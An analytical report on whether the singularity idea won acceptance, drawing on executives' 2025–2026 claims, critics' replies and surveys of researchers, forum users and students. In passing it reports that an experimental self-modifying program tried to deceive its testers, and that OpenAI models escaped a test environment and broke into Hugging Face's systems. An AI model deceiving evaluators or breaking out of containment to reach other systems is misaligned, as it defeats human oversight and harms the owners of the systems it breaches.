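The word came back when the heads of AI companies began to use it about the present.

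| Date | Speaker | What he said | Closest older meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Altman | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | The early stages of an intelligence explosion |
| 20 May 2026 | Hassabis | Humanity is standing "in the foothills of the singularity" | Any of them, since it has yet to happen |
| 22 July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | Not clear |
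| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We're now, like, in the singularity" | Accelerating change |
| 17 October 2026 | Clark | "The singularity is here" | Accelerating change |

Altman made the first of these statements in his essay "The Gentle Singularity". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people had read the essay by the following April, and says that statements like Altman's often read like a teenager's first science-fiction novel. But a writer for Fortune (2025) thought Altman might be right about the event horizon, and discussed the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program that rewrites its own code. The writer was less sure that the singularity would be gentle, because the program had tried to deceive the researchers testing it.

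The phrase "event horizon" fits the essay badly, because Altman went on to forecast the next two years. He expected AI systems to produce novel insights in 2026, and they did. In July, for example, mathematicians confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem, that someone had found with help from Anthropic's model Fable 5, as Shivam describes. Altman wrote only that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, but The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* says he predicted that robots would be "commonplace" by then.

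Hassabis made the most cautious claim. Speaking after Google's annual developer conference, he described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal for the singularity. His remark about being in the foothills implies that the singularity has not begun, so it is compatible with Good's, Vinge's or Kurzweil's version of the idea.

Musk had been saying since January that the singularity had arrived, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). His stated reason in late July was that AI was "already superhuman at many things". Pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century, and being superhuman at many things still falls well short of Good's ultraintelligent machine, which has to far surpass people in *all* intellectual activities.

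In his July remark, Altman said that AI had advanced over a decade along an exponential curve, with no single moment when everything changed, which is close to Kurzweil's view. He also recalled that people used to discuss the singularity "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way". This suggests that the idea gained a good deal of acceptance inside the industry in ten years, though he may remember the change as larger than it was. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

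Clark spoke in the most formal setting, giving the Per Jacobsson lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers at the IMF's annual meeting in Bangkok. He told them that most countries had spent half a century hiring more researchers while getting less from each one, and that AI was about to reverse this. As evidence, he said that AI systems had proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, that researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and that AI could now operate some laboratory equipment remotely.

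These examples show that AI can do frontier science, which few people would have believed in 2020. But Clark claimed that science as a whole was speeding up. To support that, he would need to show that scientists were making important discoveries more often than before, and a list of impressive discoveries from one year doesn't allow that comparison.

### The replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about superintelligence, said the threshold had not been met and that he didn't think Altman believed it had. Russell pointed out that a month earlier Altman had talked of AI doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, another researcher who worries about AI, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Both take the possibility of superintelligence very seriously, so a general dislike of the idea doesn't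 explain their replies.

Bostrom was milder. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but thought current systems lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing them to a brilliant new recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained that none of the executives had defined the word. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, therefore went through several of its older meanings:

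- **Technology beyond human control.** People can still switch AI off, he wrote, and mostly choose not to because of greed.
- **People merging with machines,** as Kurzweil expected. They clearly haven't.
- **A future nobody can foresee.** He didn't think this point had come either.
- **Good's machine that far surpasses everyone.** Marcus had a list of ten tasks that an AI as good as the best people should be able to do, and he thought current systems could do no more than two.

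The last test is the most damaging to Musk and Altman because it is the closest to what Good wrote. The first is less clear-cut. Altman's remark came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Barrat, the only expert *Business Insider* consulted who agreed with Altman, took the break-in as a sign that AI had already "slipped from our control". Marcus answered that a person at OpenAI had started the test, with the usual safeguards switched off. He is right that the models didn't set out on their own, but OpenAI did not have control during the escape, even if better safeguards could have prevented it.

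Marcus also argued that companies that had replaced staff with AI were quietly hiring people again. This counts against claims of a new age of abundance, but not against an intelligence explosion, which would begin in AI research and might take years to affect employment in other industries.

Other critics said that the executives were misreading the curve. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth said that from any point on an exponential curve, the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat. Kelly made the same objection to Kurzweil's "knee", and it applies equally well to Altman. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, added that people have used tools to make better tools since they worked with flint. He accepted that AI, unlike flint, was slowly coming to do most of the work of improving itself.

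In July 2026 Huang called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense" and said Washington should stop letting "science fiction" influence its policies, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026) reports that he also suggested people who speculate about the singularity often do so to seem intellectually superior.

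He has used the term "AGI" much more freely. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts three times that he announced its arrival, most recently in September, after OpenAI released its model Astra. In March he had defined AGI as an AI that could create a billion-dollar company, but he didn't mention this test in September. A person can consistently believe in AGI and not in a singularity. Still, both positions suit a company that sells AI chips, because claiming that AGI has arrived makes its customers' products sound powerful, and disbelief in a singularity is an argument against regulating them.

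### Was the idea accepted, or the word loosened?

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Axios defined the singularity as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". Altman has a reasonable case that this has happened, since AI systems already write much of the code that goes into AI research, though how far this speeds up progress is uncertain. He has almost no case under Good's definition. Altman and Russell could agree on what AI can do and still disagree about whether the singularity has arrived.

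People now use the word more loosely when they apply it to the present. Vinge imagined a change that might take a day or two and would leave people unable to follow events. People who say they are "in" the singularity now usually mean a period of fast progress that could last for years, while they continue to run companies and make forecasts. Brooks described the singularity in a similar way in 2008.

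The idea itself has also gained ground, and the best evidence comes from statements and plans that don't mention the word "singularity". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers to talk about "the AI exponential", but his company says that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. That claim is much closer to Good's argument than Musk's post is. Investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into Recursive Superintelligence, a company that wants to build self-improving AI, which nobody was funding when Good described it in 1965. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to start Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system to improve its own AI first.

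These people have money or careers that depend on the idea, so they are hardly typical. Bond prices give some indication of what a wider group of investors expects. The economist Basil Halperin argues that if people expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Growth of 10% a year would therefore mean real rates of around 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes only part of that to spending on AI. He expects something like the dot-com boom at twice the speed, but not yet the singularity.

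Roytburg also reports a study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. Halperin thinks this suggests that the models disappointed investors. It could also mean that the models frightened them, since nervous investors buy government bonds, which pushes yields down. In either case, few investors seem to be preparing for the growth that Altman and Amodei talk about.

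Politicians had meanwhile taken up the vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which the Associated Press covered in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The voluntary accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, all of which a company could adopt without expecting a superintelligence. Nvidia was among the signatories, two months after Huang dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

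## Did AI researchers come to accept it?

Executives have companies to promote, so their remarks are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Surveys of researchers, which date back to 1972, are better evidence, though most covered only when human-level machines would arrive. Those that also included questions about an intelligence explosion suggest that opinions on the two subjects changed separately. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers came to expect human-level machines 14 years earlier, but their typical estimate of the chance that an explosion would follow stayed at about 50%.

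### The first polls

In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence took part in a poll. Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing and Good at Bletchley Park, reported it the next year. He gave almost no details of the method, as AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes, so the response rate is unknown. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* lists how long the respondents expected to wait for a machine with adult human intelligence:

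| Expected wait | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | More than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 0 | 1 | 16 | 20 | 26 |

Most of them were more cautious than Good, who had thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of the forecasts had not yet been proved wrong. The 50-year forecasts ran to 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

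The respondents were also roughly divided over whether an AI "takeover" was a negligible or a substantial risk. But someone could fear a takeover without expecting machines to design better machines, so these answers are weak evidence of what the respondents thought of Good's argument.

Forty years later, Müller and Bostrom asked about superintelligence directly in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). They polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they invited (31%) replied. According to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter report on the same poll, the first group was 88 people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI that Müller organized. The other three groups were participants in conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field.

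The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines would reach human level, meaning they could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. They put the chance of superintelligence at 10% within two years of such machines arriving and 75% within thirty. The most cited authors put these chances at 5% and 50%. Their answers are probably the better guide to mainstream opinion, although only 29 of them replied. People from the AGI conferences, who are likely to think AGI achievable, supplied 72 of the 170 replies. They also gave the earliest dates, as *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes in its review of earlier surveys.

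### Is the argument "broadly correct"?

The best evidence of change comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and it kept almost all the questions the same.

In one survey question, respondents estimate how likely it is that an argument for an intelligence explosion is "broadly correct". The argument is that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. In less than five years, this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast.

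For the first survey, Katja Grace and her colleagues invited everyone who had published at two major machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people (21%) replied. They answered in 2016, so these are not opinions from 2015, as the conference date might suggest. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives their answers:

| Quite likely (81–100%) | Likely (61–80%) | About even (41–60%) | Unlikely (21–40%) | Quite unlikely (0–20%) |
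|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 17% | 21% | 24% | 26% |

Half the respondents thought the argument was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. If we take the midpoint of the band each person chose, the average probability was about 43%. This is far from acceptance, but much less dismissive than the AAAI panel had been seven years earlier.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also reports more support for a slower version. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level machines, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty.

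The next two surveys repeated the question about the argument, along with one about how soon machines would become "vastly better" than people at all professions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the median answers:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | About even | About even | About even |
| Chance that machines are vastly better 2 years after reaching human level | 10% | 10% | 10% |
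| Chance that they are vastly better 30 years after | 50% | 60% | 60% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes these results as "remarkably stable", but the first row is weaker evidence of this than it looks. In 2016 exactly half of the respondents chose a band below "about even", which put the median at the very bottom of that band. The share who thought the argument likely could therefore have risen from 29% to almost 50% without changing the published median. AI Impacts also asked a random subset of respondents each question, in this case 232, 386 and 299 people, so a change of a few percentage points could be chance.

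The other two rows are better evidence because respondents could give any percentage. Those answers changed little or not at all. ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys. If it had persuaded many researchers that a runaway was likely, the 10% figure should have risen.

The question's wording also makes "acceptance" hard to interpret. Someone who expects AI to speed up research but doubts that it could speed it up tenfold in five years might still call the argument "broadly" correct. The argument is also only that the loop *could* have this effect. This may be why the median respondent thought the argument had about an even chance of being right, but gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people within two years.

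AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, covers the dates researchers predicted and their fears, but not their answers about an intelligence explosion.

A newer poll suggests that many researchers now think self-improvement has begun. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would be capable of recursive self-improvement with little human involvement. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2% said such AI already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years, and 2.9% said it would never exist. But only 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed, so most of those who believed self-improvement had started did not think it had produced superintelligence yet.

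These figures can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts results, because Cybernews didn't ask whether progress would become ten times as fast. The poll was also so small that, even with a random sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from 18% to 35%, rather than the reported 26.2%.

### Earlier dates for human-level machines

Expected dates changed much more. AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and, as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) quotes the instructions, to "think feasibility, not adoption".

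| Survey | Authors invited from | Replies | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | The same 2 conferences | 738 | 17% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 5 conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | The same 6 venues | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 |

The last survey's figures come from Portfolio, which also reports that AI Impacts received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

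Researchers hardly changed their forecast in the first six years, then brought it forward by twelve years in a single year. The success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 is the obvious explanation, though AI Impacts also widened its pool of researchers in 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* supports the impression that little changed before 2023. It describes a 2019 survey of some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

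Earlier dates for HLMI can make an explosion seem closer even to someone who finds the argument for it no more convincing. Suppose a researcher has always given the argument a 50% chance of being right. When she gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061, she gave a 25% chance that machines able to set off an explosion would exist by then. If she now gives HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042, that 25% chance also moves nineteen years earlier. Her acceptance, in the sense used in this report, has not changed, but she has much more reason to worry about an explosion during her own career.

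The dates also depend heavily on wording. AI Impacts asked other respondents when it would be possible to automate every *occupation*. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job, so this should happen no later than HLMI. But in 2024 researchers gave an even chance of it only by 2098, 56 years after their date for HLMI. In 2023 the gap was 69 years, with dates of 2047 and 2116. Each researcher saw only one of the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the result suggests that many had no firm date in mind and answered according to what the wording made them picture, which may have been something a computer does for "task" and nurses and plumbers for "occupation".

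A smaller problem is that the published years are less exact than they look. Each researcher gives a few points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's points and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The trend is more reliable, because both the HLMI date and the date for automating all occupations have moved earlier since 2022.

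Researchers did not become more eager for HLMI as they came to expect it sooner. Portfolio reports that their median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. For the next five years, 34% preferred faster AI progress, 34% preferred slower progress and 29% preferred the current pace.

### Seniority, region and who replies

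*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found that in 2016 neither researchers' seniority nor their citation counts predicted the date they gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If younger researchers had been quicker to accept the idea of a singularity, junior researchers should have given earlier dates.

This is only a weak test of a difference between generations. Most authors at machine-learning conferences are fairly young, so comparing junior and senior authors partly means comparing people in their twenties with people in their thirties and forties. The result is also about dates, not the explosion argument, and it comes from before ChatGPT. Still, it doesn't support the view that belief was spreading from the youngest researchers to older ones.

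Where researchers had studied as undergraduates mattered far more. In the same survey, those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. That 44-year difference is more than twice the change in the overall date between 2016 and 2024. A change in who publishes at these conferences could therefore move the overall date even if no one changed their mind.

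Given the response rates, people who take superintelligence seriously may be more likely to reply. Grace describes several precautions in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received about $50. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. A rival survey of about 4,250 AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%.

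Grace also looked at respondents who had given little or no thought to machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate for the risk of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This is good evidence that a few worried activists did not produce the risk figures. It is weaker evidence against a broader bias, since people who expect a field to go far may be more likely to enter it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this bias among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

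Some biases had the opposite effect. In 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to reply and expected HLMI sooner, so a representative survey would probably have found an earlier date. Portfolio adds that the 2024 survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find respondents.

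Researchers seem to have changed their minds about the dates. The response rate has halved since 2016, so the dates could instead have moved because sceptics stopped replying. But that should also have changed the answers about an intelligence explosion, and those hardly moved, at least up to 2023.

### The forecasters' panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has polled the same group every month since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also polls "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median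 expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

These dates are later than the 2042 in AI Impacts' last survey, even though the panel answered in spring 2026, well over a year after that survey. They also assume that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' overall forecast is later still. Someone with exactly the median expert's views would see an 80% chance of AGI this century but only half that, 40%, by 2050, and would put the chance at 50% some years after that.

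The definitions don't explain the gap. HLMI includes physical work, so it should arrive later than the panel's AGI, which has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. But the panel's question also requires most members to agree that AGI exists, which could take years of argument, as the dispute over Altman's and Huang's announcements suggests. Economists may also expect more practical obstacles than machine-learning researchers do. The eight-year difference between 2042 and 2050 is small compared with the 56-year difference that AI Impacts got by asking about occupations instead of tasks.

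The institute has also had trouble with wording. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match, but it reported the answers as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects to this and to the scenarios themselves, calling the slowest "extremely aggressive". The first objection is right. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario thinks there is almost no chance, rather than a 23% chance, that the panel as a whole will judge progress to have been rapid.

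The institute also wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

None of these dates shows whether the panel expects a runaway. The institute came closest to asking about one in its 2025 pilot with METR on faster AI progress, but only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters took part, so replacing a few of them could have changed the result.

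### Hofstadter changes his mind

Surveys of different people in different years can't show why any one person changed their mind. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who spoke after Kurzweil at the 2006 Singularity Summit, explained in some detail why he changed his.

He had never ruled out a singularity, but in 2008 he still thought it was probably centuries away. He disliked Kurzweil's books partly because they mixed sensible and absurd ideas so thoroughly that he found it hard to tell them apart. As late as June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, had no idea what it was talking about. He and a colleague had asked it nonsensical questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time, and it had answered them seriously.

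A year later, in an interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he feared humanity would soon be "left in the dust". He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to rival people, but now thought they might take only a few years. He was most surprised by how the machines worked. His own theory of the mind is built on loops, in which a system's activity feeds back into itself, and he had not believed that deep thinking could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction.

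The change in Hofstadter's view was less sudden than it sounds. His former student Melanie Mitchell recalls in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) that he told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that he was terrified. He was mainly afraid then that intelligence and creativity would turn out to be shallow enough for a simple program to copy. He also remained critical of language models' writing, complaining in *The Atlantic* in July 2023 that an essay GPT-4 had produced in his voice sounded nothing like him.

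His view was closer to Vinge's, since he thought the new minds might become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He did not come to accept Kurzweil's version of the singularity, in which people and machines merge, and he did not argue that machines would improve themselves in a runaway loop. By 2023, at the age of 78, he no longer thought such minds were centuries away, but he did not want them any more than he had in 2006.

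## Did young people move from dismissal to acceptance?

Hofstadter changed his mind in old age, so young people were not the only ones to do so. To show that young people in particular went from dismissing the singularity to accepting it, a researcher would need to know how many of them thought it likely around 2000 and how many think so now. The researcher would also need both figures for older people, because a change at every age would have little to do with being young. But most of the early evidence comes from enthusiasts, and most of the later evidence concerns AI in general rather than the singularity.

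### The "generation gap" of 1997

In September 1997 Damien Sullivan, who later took part in the debate with Vinge, warned the Extropians' email list that the singularity would horrify most people, since it disturbed even Vinge and some of the list's own members. Yudkowsky, who was 18, replied under the subject line "Singularity: Generation gap". Older people might find the singularity frightening, but he found it "warm and cozy, simple and obvious". He had first used a Mac at about the age of seven and felt that he had grown up in two realities, ordinary life and the world inside the computer. He sometimes confused them, and had once dragged a finger across a printed paragraph to select it.

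His claim was about belief as well as comfort. He had grown up in a world where everything changed except Moore's law. Computers always got faster, so a singularity seemed to him the logical conclusion.

Sullivan, who posted as The Low Golden Willow (1997), pointed out that he was only 22 himself. He thought people who feared the singularity were afraid of being wiped out, not uncomfortable with computers. He also rejected the argument from Moore's law. He wrote that thirty doublings multiply computing power by only a billion, which is hardly enough to show that progress has no limits.

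He granted that more young people than old would be comfortable with AI. But judging from attitudes at the California Institute of Technology, he suspected that the share of young people who would be enthusiastic about a singularity was "still minuscule". He wasn't sure how many would think one inevitable, or even possible.

Sullivan was giving his own impression of whether people at one very unusual university approved of the singularity. He declined to guess how many of them believed in it, so his remark doesn't show that young people in the 1990s dismissed the idea.

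Dan Clemmensen didn't fit Yudkowsky's theory either. He was 47 and had not encountered a computer until he was 20, yet he had concluded that the singularity was inevitable (Clemmensen, 1997). He was optimistic about the outcome, though he accepted that it could be bad. He attributed his interest in the future to science fiction, which had fascinated him since he was about nine.

Yudkowsky narrowed his claim in reply to Clemmensen. He wrote that anyone can get used to an idea, and that he had meant only that this one might have "less shock value" for his generation or the next. Anders Sandberg (1997) recalled a similar remark by Robert Söderberg, with whom he had lectured on accelerating change. Söderberg had said that the computer generation could adapt to such change, "or perhaps their children who will scare their parents".

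Those children are roughly the people who are under 30 now, so recent polls can test the prediction about comfort. The thread is poor evidence of what other people thought, because the people who wrote in it had all joined a futurist email list. Two of them, aged 18 and 47, believed in the singularity and welcomed it, while a 22-year-old was wary.

Yudkowsky's own comfort didn't last. Now 47, the age Clemmensen was then, he still believes in the intelligence explosion but has become one of the best-known people warning against it.

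### What transhumanists expected

The Extropians belonged to a wider movement, transhumanism, whose members want people to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Transhumanist organizations often surveyed their members, which left better records than an email thread. Hughes (2007) reports in *H+ and Religion* that more than 1,100 people answered the World Transhumanist Association's surveys of 2004 and 2005, 45% of them in the United States. One aim of the surveys was to find ten statements that people could use to check whether they were transhumanists.

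The association's third survey, released in January 2008, included a question closer to the idea of the singularity. Almost a third of the members who responded expected emerging technologies to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". In *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, Reynolds (2008), a critic of the movement, took "cataclysmic" to mean disastrous and was surprised that so many members would promote technologies they expected to cause disaster. Some members may have taken the word to mean only sudden and complete.

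On either reading, about two thirds of the respondents did not predict a singularity by 2040, although they belonged to an organization devoted to radical technological change. Membership in such a group is therefore poor evidence that someone expects one by then.

Other surveys of the same circle found more support when they used different wording. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank close to the movement, published the results of a July 2012 survey by Terasem, a transhumanist group. The 818 respondents chose to take part, and a few said they lived in "Narnia" or "Second Life". According to IEET, 56.5% of them predicted "accelerating progress, then Singularity" for the next 50 to 100 years, while 25.8% expected humans to progress slowly. Their question looked up to 72 years further ahead than the one that asked members about 2040, and it did not mention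 a cataclysm.

Even some people who thought a singularity plausible disliked the movement around it. IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (2013) reports that a third of the transhumanists in IEET's survey were hostile or indifferent to "singularitarianism", as were 40% of the "technoprogressives", who combine an interest in technology with left-wing politics. The article suggests a political objection, which someone could hold while still expecting a singularity. It accuses libertarians such as Thiel and Diamandis of dismissing inequality and global warming on the grounds that the singularity will solve everything.

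One of these polls compared ages, though it was about life extension. *Immortality in Our Lifetime?* (Darnovsky, 2011) describes the IEET's poll of its readers. Most of those aged 35 or over expected to die within a normal lifespan. Among younger readers, the most common answer was that radical life extension would keep them alive "for centuries at least".

The young readers were not necessarily more optimistic about the technology. If everyone expected effective treatments in 2050, a reader who was 25 in 2011 could expect to benefit at 64, while one who was 60 would be 99 if still alive. They could therefore give opposite answers even if they made the same forecast. Asking whether a singularity will happen "in your lifetime" has the same problem, because it makes young people look more willing to believe in it even if they expect it in the same year as everyone else.

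### LessWrong's dates

LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, avoided this problem by asking its users to name a year. Its surveys are also the only ones in this group in which mostly young people answered the question over more than a decade.

| Survey | Replies | Average age | Median date for the singularity | Middle half of the answers | Wait until the median date |
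|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 27 | 2067 | – | 58 years |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 27 | 2080 | 2050 to 2150 | 69 years |
| 2023 | 558 | 30.5 | 2040 | 2033 to 2060 | 17 years |

In 2011, half of the users were about 25 or younger and 43% were students. They hardly dismissed the singularity, but they didn't think it was close. A 25-year-old would be 94 by their median predicted date of 2080. In 2023, the median user was 29 and would be only 46 by the median predicted date of 2040.

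The latest predictions changed the most. In 2011 a quarter of the answers were 2150 or later, while in 2023 a quarter were 2060 or later. The cutoff for the earliest quarter of answers moved less, from 2050 to 2033. Belief did not grow steadily, since the median answer was 13 years later in 2011 than in 2009.

These users also distinguished the singularity from human-level AI. In 2023 their median date for AI that could do the intellectual work of human experts was 2030, ten years before their date for the singularity.

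The surveys mostly compare different groups of people rather than follow the same group over time. About 65% of the 2023 respondents had not taken an earlier survey, and the median age rose by only four years over twelve years, so newcomers must have replaced many of the older users. Only 397 of the 558 respondents gave a date for the singularity. Those who thought it would never happen could not give one, so the median date may leave out some of the sceptics.

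A bigger limitation is that people join LessWrong partly because they are interested in such ideas. About 50 million Americans were aged 18 to 29 in 2011. Even if only one in a thousand of them had expected a singularity, that would have been 50,000 people, more than 45 times the number who took the survey. Nearly all young Americans could have dismissed the idea while LessWrong's users took it for granted.

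The claim that ordinary young people in those years dismissed the singularity rests on anecdotes such as Sullivan's. Most had probably never heard of the idea, though those who had may well have dismissed it.

### Students in 2014 and 2024

Purdue University, in Indiana, polled 750 of its students in September 2014, before a conference there called "Dawn or Doom". The students said whether "super-intelligent computers", hundreds of times more intelligent than people, would be an enormous benefit to society or a threat to our way of life. Purdue University's *Students trust technology, but have concerns about privacy and robotics, poll shows* (2014) gives the result:

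- 43% thought they would bring about "a dawn of solutions to global problems".
- 37% thought they would bring about doom because people would be unable to control them.
- 20% didn't know.

The conference's theme shaped these options, and none of them was "this will never happen". Students who thought such machines impossible had to say they didn't know, or answer as if the machines were possible. The poll therefore measures approval and can't show how many believed in superintelligence. The six-point lead for "dawn" could also be due to chance in a sample of 750.

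The students were much keener on ordinary AI than on superintelligent computers. They expected ordinary AI to make their own lives better rather than worse by 69% to 30%, and nanotechnology by 91% to 9%. But 52% thought robots would displace millions of workers. These answers, given eight years before ChatGPT, suggest that the students neither dismissed powerful AI nor longed for it.

Ten years later, in April 2024, a survey asked Harvard undergraduates what they believed about AI's future. Of the 326 students who took part, 273 gave valid answers. About 40% expected AI to be more capable than humans in almost all regards within 30 years, according to *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024). With a sample of this size, the true figure for similar students could be from about 34% to 46%.

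That is a belief in superhuman AI, not in a runaway process, but it is much closer to a belief in the singularity than a view about jobs is. It is also less bold than it may sound, because the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 50%, seven years before the students' date.

Almost 90% of the students used generative AI, and about a quarter had begun using it instead of attending office hours and doing the required reading. Despite this heavy use, half worried about their job prospects, and 40% thought the risk of extinction from AI should be treated as urgently as pandemics and nuclear war. The students who expected superhuman AI were not necessarily the ones who feared extinction, but many students clearly took powerful AI seriously without looking forward to it.

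To find out whether the students were readier to believe than other people, we can compare them with the American public in the same month. From 15 to 17 April 2024, the polling company YouGov asked 1,113 American adults when computers would become more intelligent than people:

| Already | Before 2025 | 2025–2049 | 2050–2099 | 2100 or later | Never | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 16% | 11% | 7% | 15% | 20% |

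By these figures, 48% of adults thought computers would be more intelligent than people by 2049, slightly more than the share of Harvard students who expected AI to be better than people at almost everything by 2054. The students were judging a stronger claim, since someone can call a computer "more intelligent" for its arithmetic and memory alone. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the students were more sceptical than the public, but it also doesn't support the idea that students at a leading university had accepted superhuman AI while the wider public had not.

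The Purdue and Harvard surveys also can't serve as a before-and-after comparison, because the universities are very different, the questions covered different things, and neither survey included older people. The Purdue students are now in their thirties, so most of them no longer count as young in the national polls.

### Age and feelings about a singularity

Psychologists have rarely studied attitudes to the singularity itself. In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) surveyed 159 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They defined the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes self-improving, which is close to Good's idea. The participants' average age was 44, and more than half leaned left politically.

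Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four statements measured their feelings, such as "Technological singularity makes me feel good". Seven measured fear, including fear for future generations. Eight were about consequences, such as more jobs or more loneliness. Participants did not have to say whether a singularity was likely, so the study measures whether they approved of the idea rather than whether they believed it would happen.

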